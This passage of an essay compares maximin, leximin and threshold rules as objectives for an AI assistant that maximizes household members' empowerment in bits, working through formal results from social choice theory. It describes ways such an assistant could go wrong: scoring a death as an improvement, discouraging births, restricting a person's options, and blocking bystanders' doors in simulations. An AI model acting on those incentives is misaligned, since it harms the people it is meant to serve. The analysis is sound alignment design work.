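How hard it is to raise someone's empowerment depends on the kind of help as well as the person. Suppose Ana uses a wheelchair and the house has steps at every door. Hours of physiotherapy may add almost nothing to her empowerment, while a ramp that takes an afternoon to install adds two bits. An assistant that had tried only physiotherapy would record her as a resource sink. Before anyone limits the help she receives, they should find out whether the low return comes from her injury or from the kind of help offered.

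Infants have little empowerment now and a great deal later, so their ranking depends heavily on the horizon. Over a month, a baby would have by far the least empowerment in the house, and much of what her parents do would look like disempowerment. A stair gate, for instance, reduces the number of places she can crawl to. A maximin assistant with a horizon of a few minutes might open the gate, since her empowerment rises as soon as she can reach the stairs. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that gives weight to future power to handle this better, because it would weigh the brief gain against the later loss from an injury and provide dangerous options only if harm seemed unlikely. Over twenty years, the baby may have more empowerment than her grandparents, in which case a maximin assistant would give them priority over her.

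The assistant's opinion of how well people choose also affects who has least. In Heitzig and Potham's model, someone facing $k$ options picks the one that serves their goal with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1},$$

where $\beta$ measures the person's accuracy. Give Ana and Ben the same eight options, which amount to 3 bits of channel capacity each. If the assistant models Ben with $\beta = 3$ and Ana with $\beta = 2$, then (with their exponent of 2) Ben has 2.1 bits and Ana has 1.1. Lengthening the menu cannot help her. Her figure peaks at six options, at 1.09 bits, so a maximin assistant that controlled only the menu would take two options away from her, for a gain of less than 0.02 bits.

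Ana might welcome the shorter menu, or she might find it insulting, particularly if her supposed errors were choices that the assistant did not understand. A model trained on everyone else is likely to rate people with unusual aims as inaccurate. The assistant gives Ana priority because it estimates that she chooses poorly, and the same estimate leads it to restrict her choices. If the estimate is right, helping her choose better would do far more than any change to the menu. Raising her accuracy from 2 to 3 would give her the same 2.1 bits as Ben. Heitzig and Potham suspect that an assistant with their objective would teach people useful skills and give them information, though they have not tested this.

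### The dying and the dead

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay proposing human empowerment as the goal of advanced AI, notes that a person's empowerment falls toward zero as death approaches. A dying person is therefore likely to become the least empowered member of any group, however much empowerment they had before. If the assistant counts dead people as having 0 bits, the minimum stays at zero after the death, and every later plan ties under maximin. If the assistant instead drops dead people from the profile, Ana's death turns (1, 3, 3) into (3, 3), and a maximin optimizer would score her death as an improvement because the minimum rises by 2 bits.

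Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, ran into the same problem with an agent designed to raise people's satisfaction. The agent learns a model of the world that includes the people in it. For each possible future, it shows every modeled person an interactive simulation of that future and asks them to value it between 0 and 1. Hibbard's basic version maximizes the average of these values. He then tries Rawls's alternative, in which the agent maximizes the lowest value:

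$$\min_{d \in D} u_d,$$

where $D$ is the set of people and $u_d$ is the value that person $d$ assigns.

Maximin has difficulty with people who are dissatisfied whatever happens. Someone who gives every future a value close to zero has almost no influence on an agent that maximizes the average, because they add nearly the same amount to every future's score. Under maximin, the same person holds the minimum near zero in every future. If their values are exactly equal, the agent has no basis for choosing between futures. If their values differ slightly, the agent follows that slight preference and ignores everyone else. Maximin over empowerment is somewhat less exposed to this problem, because being miserable doesn't lower Ana's empowerment, but an unconscious housemate would still hold the minimum near zero.

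The other difficulty arises when the model predicts that the person with the lowest value will die. If the agent assigns that person zero, or keeps their last value, it may find no action that raises the minimum. If it removes them, or gives them more than their last value, it may act to cause the death. Hibbard concludes that maximin is the wrong objective and replaces it with an average of $f(u_d)$, where $f$ rises with $u_d$ but more slowly at higher values, so that improvements for dissatisfied people count for more. With an average, a zero for someone who dies lowers the score, but the agent can still raise it by helping the living. He also objects to maximin on political grounds, since even the most progressive societies do not confine their help to their least fortunate citizens.

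Hibbard considers a compromise that would remove people from the list only after they die. While Ana is alive, she is on the list, and any plan that kills her scores zero. After she dies, the assistant plans for Ben and Chloe. This removes the incentive to kill, but the assistant's standard changes when someone dies, and its earlier plans don't take that change into account. Hibbard rejects the compromise because this is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. The inconsistency seems acceptable if it gives us an assistant that doesn't benefit from deaths. A harder problem remains if Ana will die this month whatever anyone does. If the assistant measures her empowerment at the end of the month, she scores zero under every plan, and maximin again can't rank the plans. If it adds up her empowerment over her remaining days, her total is low but can be raised slightly, so the assistant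 may devote all its resources to giving her one more hour of life, as in Arrow's medical case.

Births raise the opposite difficulty. If the housemates have 2, 3 and 3 bits and a baby is born with half a bit, the minimum falls from 2 to 0.5. An assistant that scored whoever was present at the end of the year would have a reason to discourage the couple from having a child. Hibbard's agent scores the people who exist when it makes the plan. He chose this so that the agent would not create new people who are easy to please, but it would also stop a maximin agent from preventing the birth of people who are hard to empower. He suggests that existing members could decide by consensus who is added to the people the agent scores. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics and who counts as human to arise in very large settings, but the baby example shows that the population question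 can also arise in a household.

### People who give up their options

Some people have few options because they chose to. Suppose Ana joins a religious order and gives away nearly everything she owns. If she could leave tomorrow and recover her old life, her empowerment has hardly changed. If the vow is binding, her empowerment falls and she becomes the least empowered person in the house. A maximin assistant would then prioritize restoring the options she gave up over helping Ben and Chloe, who do want their options.

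Designers could count the options she had before the decision, when many ways of life were still open to her. This respects her choice, but if she took the vow at eighteen and regrets it at forty, the assistant would still credit her with everything she could have done at eighteen and so give her no help. A reasonable compromise is to ask her occasionally whether she wants the options back, but the assistant would then be relying on what she wants, which the empowerment measure was meant to avoid.

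A related worry is that people will throw options away to get priority. Measured in bits, they don't gain by doing this. Say the profile is (1, 3, 3) and the assistant has three hours to give, each of which now adds one bit for whoever receives it. Under leximin, Ana gets two hours and the three share the last, so everyone ends with 3.33 bits. If Ben first discards two bits, the profile becomes (1, 1, 3), Ana and Ben get an hour and a half each, and the result is (2.5, 2.5, 3). All three, including Ben, end with less than if he had kept his options.

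Ben may still want to discard options, because he doesn't value every bit equally. If the two discarded bits were a radio with four stations that he never listened to, and the assistant makes up for them with time in the car, he loses something useless and gains 1.5 bits of something he wants instead of 0.33. Hiding options benefits him even more. If he only conceals the two bits, he ends with 4.5, while Ana ends with 2.5 instead of 3.33. Concealment is therefore the likelier abuse of a leximin assistant, and it most hurts the person the rule was meant to protect.

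### Leaving people out, grouping them, capping the cost

Rawls avoided many of the hard cases by restricting his theory to people who are fully cooperating members of society over a complete life. He left severe disability for later and allowed that his principles might turn out to be wrong for it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that a theory is deeply flawed if it considers people with cognitive disabilities only after choosing its basic principles. She prefers an account based on what each person can do and be, which is closer to empowerment.

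For an assistant, the restriction would be worse than the problem it solves. Rawls can postpone the question because his theory does not act on anyone in the meantime, but an assistant acts on everyone within reach. If Ana is missing from its profile, nothing in its objective stops it from blocking her door, as the simulated assistants blocked bystanders. If she were included, the objective would at least take her options into account, even if she became a resource sink.

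Comparing groups instead of individuals is closer to Rawls, who wrote of representative members of social positions. A housing association's assistant might compare the average empowerment of its tenants, subtenants and owners, so that one person whose figure can't be raised would no longer determine whom it helps. But the average can hide that person, since nine subtenants with 3 bits each and one with none average 2.7. To raise the average of the worst-off group, the assistant would first help the members who gain fastest, as under the sum rule, and anyone who gained only 0.05 bits per hour would come last. Heitzig and Potham mention another use of groups, measuring what each set of people can achieve together and including those figures in the total. Individuals would still be counted as groups of one, so this would not hide Ana, but it would not solve the problem of her low figure either.

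The remaining option is to limit the burden on the others. Existing practice already does this to some extent. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, observes that people do not generally regard it as reasonable accommodation to place an excessive burden on those around a disabled person for a small gain. But the form of the limit matters. If the assistant stopped helping Ana whenever the others would lose more than ten bits for each bit she gained, she would get nothing in the 40-hour example, where they lose twenty. A cap of 30 hours works better, with a result of (2.5, 8, 8), though it does nothing about the veto. A third kind of limit would rule out any large loss to one person for the sake of a tiny gain to another, however many people were on either side.

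This last kind is appealing because it seems to give the worst-off priority without making that priority absolute. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne explore whether a moral theory can do this and so fall between utilitarianism and leximin. Two of them had already found a serious obstacle to such a theory.

### Two tyrannies

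Sakamoto quotes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and electrical equipment is crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many millions are watching. It would be a tyranny of aggregation if the small annoyances of enough viewers could add up to outweigh his agony and justify leaving him there. Arrow's medical case illustrates the opposite, a tyranny of non-aggregation, in which a tiny gain to the worst-off person justifies great losses to any number of others.

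Most people would like to avoid both. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, show that on fairly weak assumptions they cannot. Two of the axioms are familiar: weak Pareto, and a version of Pigou–Dalton under which an equalizing transfer never makes things worse. The other three, as Sakamoto states them, come to this:

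- Minimal aggregation: for at least one size of group, a small enough loss to one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough. The amounts may differ from case to case.
- Minimal non-aggregation: there are a low level and a high level of welfare, and a larger and a smaller amount, such that giving the larger amount to one of the poorest people, who stays below the low level, is worth taking the smaller amount from each of any number of the richest, who are above the high level.
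- Replication invariance: if one profile is at least as good as another, the same is true when both are copied any number of times.

No ranking satisfies all five. To see why, let the low level be 2 bits and the high level 9, and suppose a gain of 1 bit at the bottom is worth a loss of 0.01 bits to each person at the top. Ana, Ben and Chloe's house starts at (1, 10, 10). Minimal aggregation accepts some small loss to Ana if Ben and Chloe gain enough. Suppose that (0.99, 15, 15) qualifies. Replication invariance then makes the same change acceptable across 100,000 identical houses.

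Minimal non-aggregation allows giving one of the Anas a whole bit while taking 0.01 bits from every Ben and Chloe. Pigou–Dalton then allows sharing her bit equally among all 100,000 Anas. Each round of these two steps adds 0.00001 bits to every Ana's figure and takes 0.01 bits from everyone else's.

| Stage | Each Ana | Each Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10 |
| After the aggregation step | 0.99 | 15 |
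| After 1 round | 0.99001 | 14.99 |
| After 501 rounds | 0.99501 | 9.99 |

Every step was at least as good as the one before, yet everyone ends with less than they had at the start, which weak Pareto forbids. We therefore have to give up at least one of the assumptions. Fleurbaey and Tungodden show that if we keep non-aggregation and replication invariance, the ranking must follow maximin, which gives the worst-off full priority even when a tiny gain for them imposes substantial sacrifices on any number of the well-off. If we give up non-aggregation, enough football viewers can outweigh Jones. Hibbard's curved average rejects non-aggregation, because it still counts small gains to very satisfied people, and there is no limit to how many such people there may be.

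An exception based on numbers, such as accepting a loss of 0.01 bits to a poor person if at least a thousand people gain 1 bit each, conflicts with minimal non-aggregation. Sakamoto proves this even without replication invariance or Pigou–Dalton. Suppose there are 101 poor people and 10,201,000 (101 × 101 × 1,000) rich ones. First, each poor person in turn gains 1 bit while every rich person loses 0.01 bits, so each rich person loses 1.01 bits in total. Then each poor person loses 0.01 bits 101 times, and each time a different thousand rich people gain 1 bit apiece. Everyone ends 0.01 bits below where they started.

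An exception based on proportions works better. Sakamoto shows that a rule can accept a small loss to one person when a large enough share of the whole population gains enough, and still satisfy minimal non-aggregation, anonymity and strong Pareto. But such a rule must give up replication invariance. So does Fleurbaey and Tungodden's own solution, a graded rule in which each person's weight is a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below them. If the fraction is one half, (0.99, 15, 15) scores about 12.2 in a single house and beats (1, 10, 10), which scores 8.5. For ten such houses taken together, the first option scores about 2.01 and loses to the second, which scores about 2.02, because the ten Anas now hold nearly all the weight.

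Replication invariance matters in practice for software that runs in many homes. If a developer gives it up, the assistant may make the right choice in each house, yet the combined result may be wrong under the same rule applied to all customers at once. The developer would then have to decide whether the rule applies to a household or to everyone who uses the product. An assistant in a single house, with one Ana and two other people, might never encounter this conflict.

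## Guaranteeing everyone a threshold of options

Leximin gives the least empowered person priority however much that person already has, whereas a threshold rule weakens or ends that priority once people have enough. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher who began the modern debate, argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters morally that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same. He thought that if everyone had enough, it would be "of no moral consequence" that some had more.

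Much existing policy fits this idea. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, connects the idea's appeal to widely held views, such as that the state should meet basic needs and ensure basic freedoms. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) gives the example of two-tier health care, where everyone gets basic treatment and some people buy insurance for more. An assistant would follow the same pattern if it guaranteed each housemate a basic range of options and then stopped comparing the housemates.

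Frankfurt also argued against equal shares when there is too little to go around. Suppose ten people each need five units of some resource to survive, and only forty units exist. Equal shares give everyone four units, and all ten die. Giving five units each to eight people saves as many as possible.

Roger Crisp gave a different argument for a threshold in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003). He asks us to imagine giving fine wine to either the rich or the super-rich. Hardly anyone thinks the merely rich have a stronger claim because they are worse off. Crisp infers that priority for the worse-off rests on compassion, which no longer applies once people are doing well enough. His principle gives absolute priority to benefits for people below that threshold. These benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, the more recipients there are and the larger the benefits are. Nobody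 above the threshold has priority, and trivial benefits get none even below it.

### Casal's two theses

Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) splits the view into two claims that people can accept separately. The positive thesis is that it matters specially that people reach the threshold. The negative thesis is that distribution above the threshold doesn't matter, or at least that egalitarian and prioritarian reasons no longer apply there. (Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.)

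Casal mainly criticizes the negative thesis. Suppose the threshold is 3 bits, Ana has 3 and Ben has 20, and the assistant has a spare hour in which it could give either of them one more bit. Under the negative thesis, the assistant has no reason to choose Ana over Ben. Crisp's wine example, in which this indifference looks sensible, involves a luxury and people who already have almost everything, so it tells us little about someone who has only just reached the threshold.

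*Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* points out that Casal's formulation of the negative thesis doesn't mention limitarianism, the view that there is an upper limit to how much anyone should have. A household could therefore ignore most inequality above 3 bits and still object to Ben holding the only key to someone else's room.

Liam Shields keeps the threshold without the negative thesis. He holds that our reasons to benefit people change at the threshold but do not end there. A simple version counts each bit below the threshold $w$ times and each bit above it once. With the threshold at 3 bits, the four plans for the shared house score $6w + 4$, $7w + 2$, $8w$ and $6w$. Plan 3 wins if $w$ is above 2, and Plan 1 wins if $w$ is below 2. Ben's surplus still counts, so a large enough gain for him could outweigh a loss for Ana. This answers Casal's objection only in part, because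 a bit for Ana at 3 bits still counts the same as a bit for Ben at 20. Shields's view allows a further priority for the worse-off above the threshold, which would favor Ana.

### Counting people or measuring shortfalls

The positive thesis leaves open how to compare plans when some people are below the threshold. Write $\tau$ for the threshold and $x_i$ for each person's bits. The headcount rule, which is Frankfurt's, selects the plan with the most people at or above $\tau$. The shortfall rule selects the plan that minimizes

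$$\sum_i \max(0,\ \tau - x_i),$$

the total number of bits by which people fall short. A mixed rule gives absolute priority to reducing shortfalls, and then uses the total surplus above the threshold to break ties.

Three bits is eight outcomes, and no plan for the house gets Ana that far.

| | Plan 1 (0, 6, 4) | Plan 2 (1, 4, 4) | Plan 3 (2, 3, 3) | Plan 4 (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with at least 3 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
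| Total shortfall | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total bits | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The headcount rule ties Plans 1, 2 and 3, because in all three Ben and Chloe have enough and Ana does not. If the assistant breaks the tie by choosing the highest total, it picks Plan 1 and leaves Ana with no say. Her bits don't affect the headcount while she has fewer than 3, so the assistant can trade them for a larger gain to Ben. If it used leximin to break the tie, it would pick Plan 3.

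The shortfall rule and the mixed rule both pick Plan 3 without a tie-break. But the shortfall rule ties Plan 1 with Plan 4, because it treats one person who is three bits short the same as three people who are each one bit short. Squaring the shortfalls before adding them gives more weight to larger ones and ranks Plan 4 well above Plan 1.

The headcount rule can also favor taking from people far below the threshold to lift someone just over it. It ranks (0, 3) above (1, 2.9), so Ana loses her only bit and Ben gains a tenth of one. Alcantud and colleagues compare this to triage, where it may be better for at least one person to live decently than for everyone to have a life hardly worth living. They also describe a dilemma for the rule's defenders, which they credit to Casal. A low threshold makes triage easier to accept, but most of what happens then makes no difference to the ranking, while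 a high threshold reduces this problem but makes the sacrifices harder to justify. With a threshold of 1 bit, Plan 2 fully meets the headcount rule because everyone reaches the threshold, though Ana has two outcomes and the others have sixteen. With a threshold of 6 bits, the rule selects Plan 1, the only plan that gets anyone that far.

### What the headcount rule assumes

Alcantud and colleagues prove that the headcount rule is the only ordering that satisfies four axioms. They measure well-being from 0 (the lowest attainable level) to 1 (the highest). In an earlier version, they stated the rule for opportunities, measured as chances of success. Opportunities are closer to empowerment than well-being is.

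- Monotonicity: a plan that gives someone more and nobody less is at least as good. Unlike strong Pareto, this permits a tie.
- Separability: people who fare the same under both plans don't affect the ranking.
- Prioritarian threshold: there is some level at which it is better for everyone to be than for one person to fall below it, even if all the others rise together as high as possible.
- Absolute individual improvement: if $x$ is better than $y$, raising one person to the maximum in $x$ cannot make $x$ worse than $y$, whatever happens to that person's figure in $y$.

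Anonymity follows from these four axioms, so the theorem doesn't have to assume it. The last axiom is the most open to question. Suppose nobody in the house can have more than 6 bits. Under one plan Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 2, and under another Ana has 0 and Ben has 2.5. The sum rule and the headcount rule both rank the first plan higher. If Ana's figure rises to 6 in the first plan and 5.9 in the second, the sum rule switches to the second plan, because Ben's gain of half a bit outweighs Ana's loss of a tenth. The axiom rules out this switch, even though Ben is below the threshold and Ana has nearly everything she could have. Alcantud and colleagues say that anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable must reject the rule, and they do not defend this one as compelling.

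A second theorem replaces monotonicity and absolute individual improvement with a principle of noninterference, which Alcantud and colleagues trace to John Stuart Mill. Suppose one plan ranks above another, and then one person gains under both plans, or loses under both, while everyone else's figures stay the same. If that person still has more under the first plan, the second plan must not now rank above the first.

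Leximin violates this principle. It ranks (2, 3) above (1, 5), with Ana's figure first. If Ana inherits a car and gains five bits under both plans, the profiles become (7, 3) and (6, 5), and leximin switches to the plan that gives her less. That seems reasonable, since Ben now has fewer options than she does. Noninterference is more attractive for losses. If Ana carelessly breaks her own bicycle, the assistant shouldn't respond by choosing a plan that reduces her options even further.

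The headcount rule fails even weak Pareto. It ties (3, 3, 3) with (20, 20, 20), and (0, 0, 0) with (2.9, 2.9, 2.9). An optimizer following it would therefore have even less reason to keep Ben's car charged than one following maximin. The rule also violates Hammond equity and Pigou–Dalton, since it ranks (3.5, 0) above (2.5, 1). A tie-break can restore Pareto, but only by giving up noninterference, because no ordering satisfies both unless one person is a dictator.

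Alcantud and colleagues also describe a version with two thresholds, which first counts the people above the lower threshold and then uses the higher one to break ties. With thresholds of 1 and 3 bits, this version excludes Plan 1 because Ana falls below 1 bit, and it ranks Plans 2 and 3 equally.

### Priority below the threshold, a sum above it

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, partly formalize Crisp's view. Their rule first compares plans by

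$$\sum_{x_i < \tau} \left[g(x_i) - \delta_L\right]$$

and, if these sums are equal, by

$$\sum_{x_i \ge \tau} \left[g(x_i) - \delta_H\right].$$

The function $g$ turns a person's level into a score. Below the threshold, the score rises more and more slowly as the level increases, so gains to people further down count for more. Above the threshold, $g$ may be a straight line, in line with Crisp's view. The constant $\delta_L$ is at least as high as any score below the threshold, so each person below the threshold lowers the first sum. Bossert and colleagues apply the rule to lifetime well-being, but the arithmetic works equally well for levels measured in bits.

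Their characterization uses ten axioms. Under the central one, absolute priority, an improvement for the group below the threshold outweighs anything that happens above it. Others include anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity on each side of the threshold and a strict Pigou–Dalton condition for transfers below it. The rule therefore avoids the large ties that the headcount rule produces.

One rule in the family gives a plan a penalty of $K + s^2$ for each person who is $s$ bits below the threshold. If $K$ is zero, the penalties are the squared shortfalls in the table above. As $K$ grows, the number of people below the threshold matters more than how far below they are, and the rule approaches Frankfurt's. Plans 1 to 4 have total penalties of $K + 9$, $K + 4$, $K + 1$ and $3K + 3$. Plan 3 always ranks first, but Plan 4 ranks below Plan 2 when $K$ is above 0.5 and below Plan 1 when $K$ is above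 3.

Frankfurt's example of ten people shows why someone might want to add a fixed penalty for each person below the threshold. Under equal shares, each person is one unit short and all ten die. If eight get enough to survive, the other two are each five units short and die. The total shortfall is 10 either way, so the simple shortfall rule is indifferent between ten deaths and two. Squaring each person's shortfall favors equal shares, with a total penalty of 10 compared with 50 for saving eight. The squared rule favors saving the eight only if the added fixed penalty is above 5.

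Bossert and colleagues also consider extending the transfer condition to cases where the giver drops below the threshold. This rules out any fixed penalty for being below the threshold, so Frankfurt's rule is no longer a limiting case. They can defend this by saying that they measure well-being instead of units of a resource, so an early death already counts as a very low level. The same question arises when empowerment is measured in bits. A fixed penalty for having fewer than three bits makes sense if the third bit lets someone leave the house alone, but it is arbitrary if reaching three bits only raises the number of outcomes from seven to eight.

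Bossert and colleagues also prove that, given absolute priority and strong Pareto, a constant critical level cannot lie below the threshold. The critical level is the level at which adding a person makes a group neither better nor worse. Suppose the threshold were 3 bits and the critical level 1, in a house where Ana has 1 bit and Ben has 4. Adding a newcomer with 1 bit would make no difference, so adding one with 2 bits would be an improvement below the threshold. By absolute priority, that improvement would outweigh anything above the threshold. The group would then rank higher if the newcomer had 2 bits than if they had 5, which contradicts strong Pareto. Therefore, anyone who joins below the threshold makes the group worse. An assistant that scored whoever was present at the end of the year would still have a reason to discourage a birth, as it did under maximin.

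### A required list of options

A threshold can be a collection of adequate option sets instead of a number, as in Savaglio and Vannucci's *Filtral Preorders and Opportunity Inequality* (2007). An adequate set stays adequate when it gains options. All inadequate sets rank equally at the bottom. Among adequate sets, one ranks above another only if it contains all of the other's options and more.

For the house, the minimum might be use of the kitchen and a bedroom door that locks. Ben would fall short if he had the car, the spare room and the garden but could not use the kitchen, even though he might have more bits than anyone else. Such a list can protect particular freedoms, as Rawls's basic liberties do, whereas a threshold in bits would let a choice of sixteen paint colors make up for the lack of a lock. But having nothing ranks the same as having everything on the list except the lock.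 Like the headcount rule, this ranking gives an assistant no reason to help someone part of the way to the minimum.

### The threshold as a constraint

So far the threshold has been part of the assistant's goal. It can also limit an assistant that is pursuing some other goal. If $U$ is how well a plan serves that goal, the assistant chooses the plan that maximizes

$$U \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \ge \tau \ \text{ for every person } i.$$

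Suppose the assistant works for Ben and the threshold is 2 bits. Only Plans 3 and 4 meet it, and the assistant picks Plan 3 because it gives Ben more empowerment. The assistant doesn't need to weigh Ana's interests against Ben's, so the rule is easier to explain to both of them than a weighted score. In the simulations where an assistant blocked a bystander's way, guaranteeing the bystander a minimum level of empowerment would have ruled out the worst cases while leaving the assistant free to serve the user.

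Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar, with the assistant helping its current principal within limits set by human power. An action is permissible if the expected long-term aggregate of everyone's power is at least what it would be if aggregate power stayed at its present level. Because this limit applies only to the aggregate, it does not guarantee any individual a minimum level of power.

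The house example shows how much difference that makes. Their aggregate penalizes low individual power, and a parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly. With $\xi = 1$, a person with $x$ bits adds a penalty of $2^{-x}$, and a lower total penalty means more aggregate power. If the house starts under Plan 4, the total penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. Under Plan 2 it is 0.5 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. A move to Plan 2 therefore passes the test if the new arrangement lasts, although Ana loses one of her two bits. With $\xi = 2$ the same move fails, so Ana's protection depends on a parameter she may not know about.

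The test also uses the present as its baseline. If Ana has nothing now, leaving her with nothing is permissible as long as aggregate power does not fall. If a permissible action turns out badly and lowers aggregate power, the next action has to meet only the lower standard. A fixed floor for each person avoids both problems but can be impossible to satisfy, as Heitzig and Potham warn about constraints on their own measure.

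At 3 bits, none of the four plans satisfies the floor, so the designers have to decide in advance what the assistant does in that case. It could do nothing, but doing nothing is also a plan and may leave Ana with less than any other plan would. It could minimize the total shortfall, which means choosing Plan 3. Or it could lower the floor until some plan satisfies it. The highest floor that any plan satisfies is 2 bits, which is also the maximin value, so a designer who chose a threshold to avoid maximin would still end up with maximin under this last option whenever no plan met the threshold.

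### Income floors in experiments

People in experiments on income have tended to prefer a floor to Rawls's difference principle. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) had groups of five students study four principles: raise the lowest income as far as possible (the difference principle), maximize the average, maximize the average above a guaranteed floor, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. Each group discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then used the group's choice to select an income distribution and paid each member according to a randomly assigned place in it, which imitates Rawls's veil of ignorance.

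*Choosing Justice* (1992), by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, reports on experiments in which 81 groups in the United States, Canada and Poland chose a rule for distributing income. About 78% chose to maximize the average income with a floor under the lowest, 12% to maximize the average alone, and 9% to maximize the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. One group chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) ran the experiment with Polish students and also found that maximizing the average with a floor was the most popular choice.

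Traub, Seidl, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) had people rank income distributions, both as recipients of one of the incomes and as outside umpires. Maximizing average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum was among the rules that described their rankings well, but leximin described them poorly.

These results count against absolute priority for the worst-off more strongly than the drink and harvest experiments supported it, because participants could choose a principle between maximin and the sum. They are weaker evidence for a threshold, because someone who gave extra weight to low incomes might also have chosen the floor as the closest principle on offer. Rawls suspected that people who set a social minimum tacitly use the difference principle to decide how high it should be.

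The result does not apply directly to an assistant. Money is easy to transfer between people, so redistribution can usually pay for an income floor. The groups did not have to consider a member whose income nothing could raise, or one who could reach the floor only if everyone else gave up nearly all their gains.

### People who cannot reach the threshold

The assistant in the earlier example has 40 hours to spend. Ana starts with 1 bit and gains 0.05 bits per hour, while Ben and Chloe start with 3 bits each and gain 1 bit per hour. With the threshold at 3 bits, Ana needs all 40 hours to reach it. The table shows what changes if the assistant has only 39 hours.

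| Rule | Result with 40 hours | Result with 39 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | (3, 3, 3) | (2.95, 3, 3) |
| Headcount, then total | (3, 3, 3) | (1, 22.5, 22.5) |
| Shortfall, then total | (3, 3, 3) | (2.95, 3, 3) |
| Floor for everyone, then total | (3, 3, 3) | no permissible plan |

(In the second row, any split of the 39 hours between Ben and Chloe gives the same total.)

The headcount rule gives Ana everything or nothing, depending on a single hour. It solves the resource-sink problem, but by giving no help to people who cannot quite reach the threshold. If the estimate of Ana's progress is wrong, she could lose all of the assistant's help. The shortfall and mixed rules continue to help her, but below the threshold they let her absorb every hour, as maximin does. Shields's weighting avoids both extremes in principle, but in this case Ana gets no time unless each of her bits counts more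 than twenty times as much as a bit above the threshold.

Knight (2022), in *Enough is too much*, argues that the standard form of sufficientarianism is excessive. This form gives lexical priority to bringing people up to the threshold, or as close to it as possible, so no other distributive goal can outweigh even a slight move toward it. Someone who will never reach the threshold therefore keeps an unlimited claim on everyone who has reached it.

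The shortfall rule leaves the same veto in place. With a threshold of 3 bits, building work that takes the house from (1, 3, 3) to (0.99, 10, 10) raises the total shortfall from 2 to 2.01, so the rule forbids it. With a threshold of 5 bits, Ben and Chloe would also start below the threshold, and the rule would allow the work because the total shortfall would fall from 8 to 4.01. A person below the threshold therefore has an absolute veto only over gains to people who already have enough. Crisp's exception for trivial benefits would lift the veto here, but someone would have to decide when a benefit stops being trivial, and the assistant's choice would change abruptly at that point.

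Someone whose empowerment is the same under every plan causes less trouble. If Ana is unconscious and has 0 bits under every plan, her shortfall never changes, so the shortfall rule compares plans by Ben's and Chloe's shortfalls. The mixed rule does the same and then compares their surpluses. Ana doesn't affect the headcount rule's ranking either. Only the floor fails, because no plan can satisfy it unless the designers exempt people whom nothing can help.

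If the assistant drops Ana from the profile when she dies, her shortfall disappears, so her death would count as an improvement under the shortfall rule. The number of people with enough options would not change, so the headcount rule would at least give the assistant no reason to prefer her death.

A threshold does help when the person can reach it without using all the available hours. If the threshold is 2 bits instead of 3, Ana needs only 20 of the 40 hours. Under the mixed rule, the assistant can then split the other 20 between Ben and Chloe, which gives (2, 13, 13). Under maximin, those 20 hours would have gone to raising Ana from 2 bits to 3.

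## Where to set the threshold

A threshold rule protects Ana only if its designers choose a suitable level, and a higher level isn't always better for her. Suppose the assistant minimizes the total shortfall and breaks ties by choosing the highest total empowerment. The table shows the total shortfall in bits.

| Threshold | Plan 1 (0, 6, 4) | Plan 2 (1, 4, 4) | Plan 3 (2, 3, 3) | Plan 4 (2, 2, 2) | Choice |
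|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Plan 2 |
| 2 bits | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Plan 3 |
| 3 bits | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Plan 3 |
| 4 bits | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | Plan 2 |
| 5 bits | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | Plan 1 |
| 6 bits | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | Plan 1 |

With the threshold at 1 bit, three of the plans meet it. The assistant chooses the one with the highest total, which gives Ana the least that the threshold allows. At 6 bits, nobody exceeds the threshold under any plan, so the total shortfall is three times the threshold, or 18 bits, minus the total. Minimizing the shortfall therefore maximizes the total, as the sum rule does.

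The change begins well before that. At a threshold of 4 bits, Ben and Chloe also fall short under Plan 3, so each bit they lose in the move from Plan 2 to Plan 3 counts as much as the bit Ana gains. Plan 3 wins at any threshold above 1 bit and below 3.5, Plan 2 wins from 3.5 up to 5, and Plan 1 wins from 5 upward. Promising everyone 6 bits therefore leaves Ana with nothing, although it sounds more generous than promising 2. Squaring the shortfalls helps because Plan 3 then wins up to 5.5 bits, but Plan 1 still wins from 9.5 upward.

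The threshold can also limit what the others have. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that, under conditions likely to hold in practice, a duty to maintain a social minimum becomes a duty to maintain a social maximum at the same level. This can happen in the earlier example, where an assistant has 40 hours to spend and Ana gains options far more slowly than Ben and Chloe. A threshold of 3 bits leads to (3, 3, 3), one of 5 bits to (2.8, 5, 5), and one of 20 bits to (1.3, 20, 20). Ben and Chloe stop exactly at the threshold each time because all the remaining hours go to Ana, and a higher threshold leaves fewer hours for her.

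### A hair's breadth

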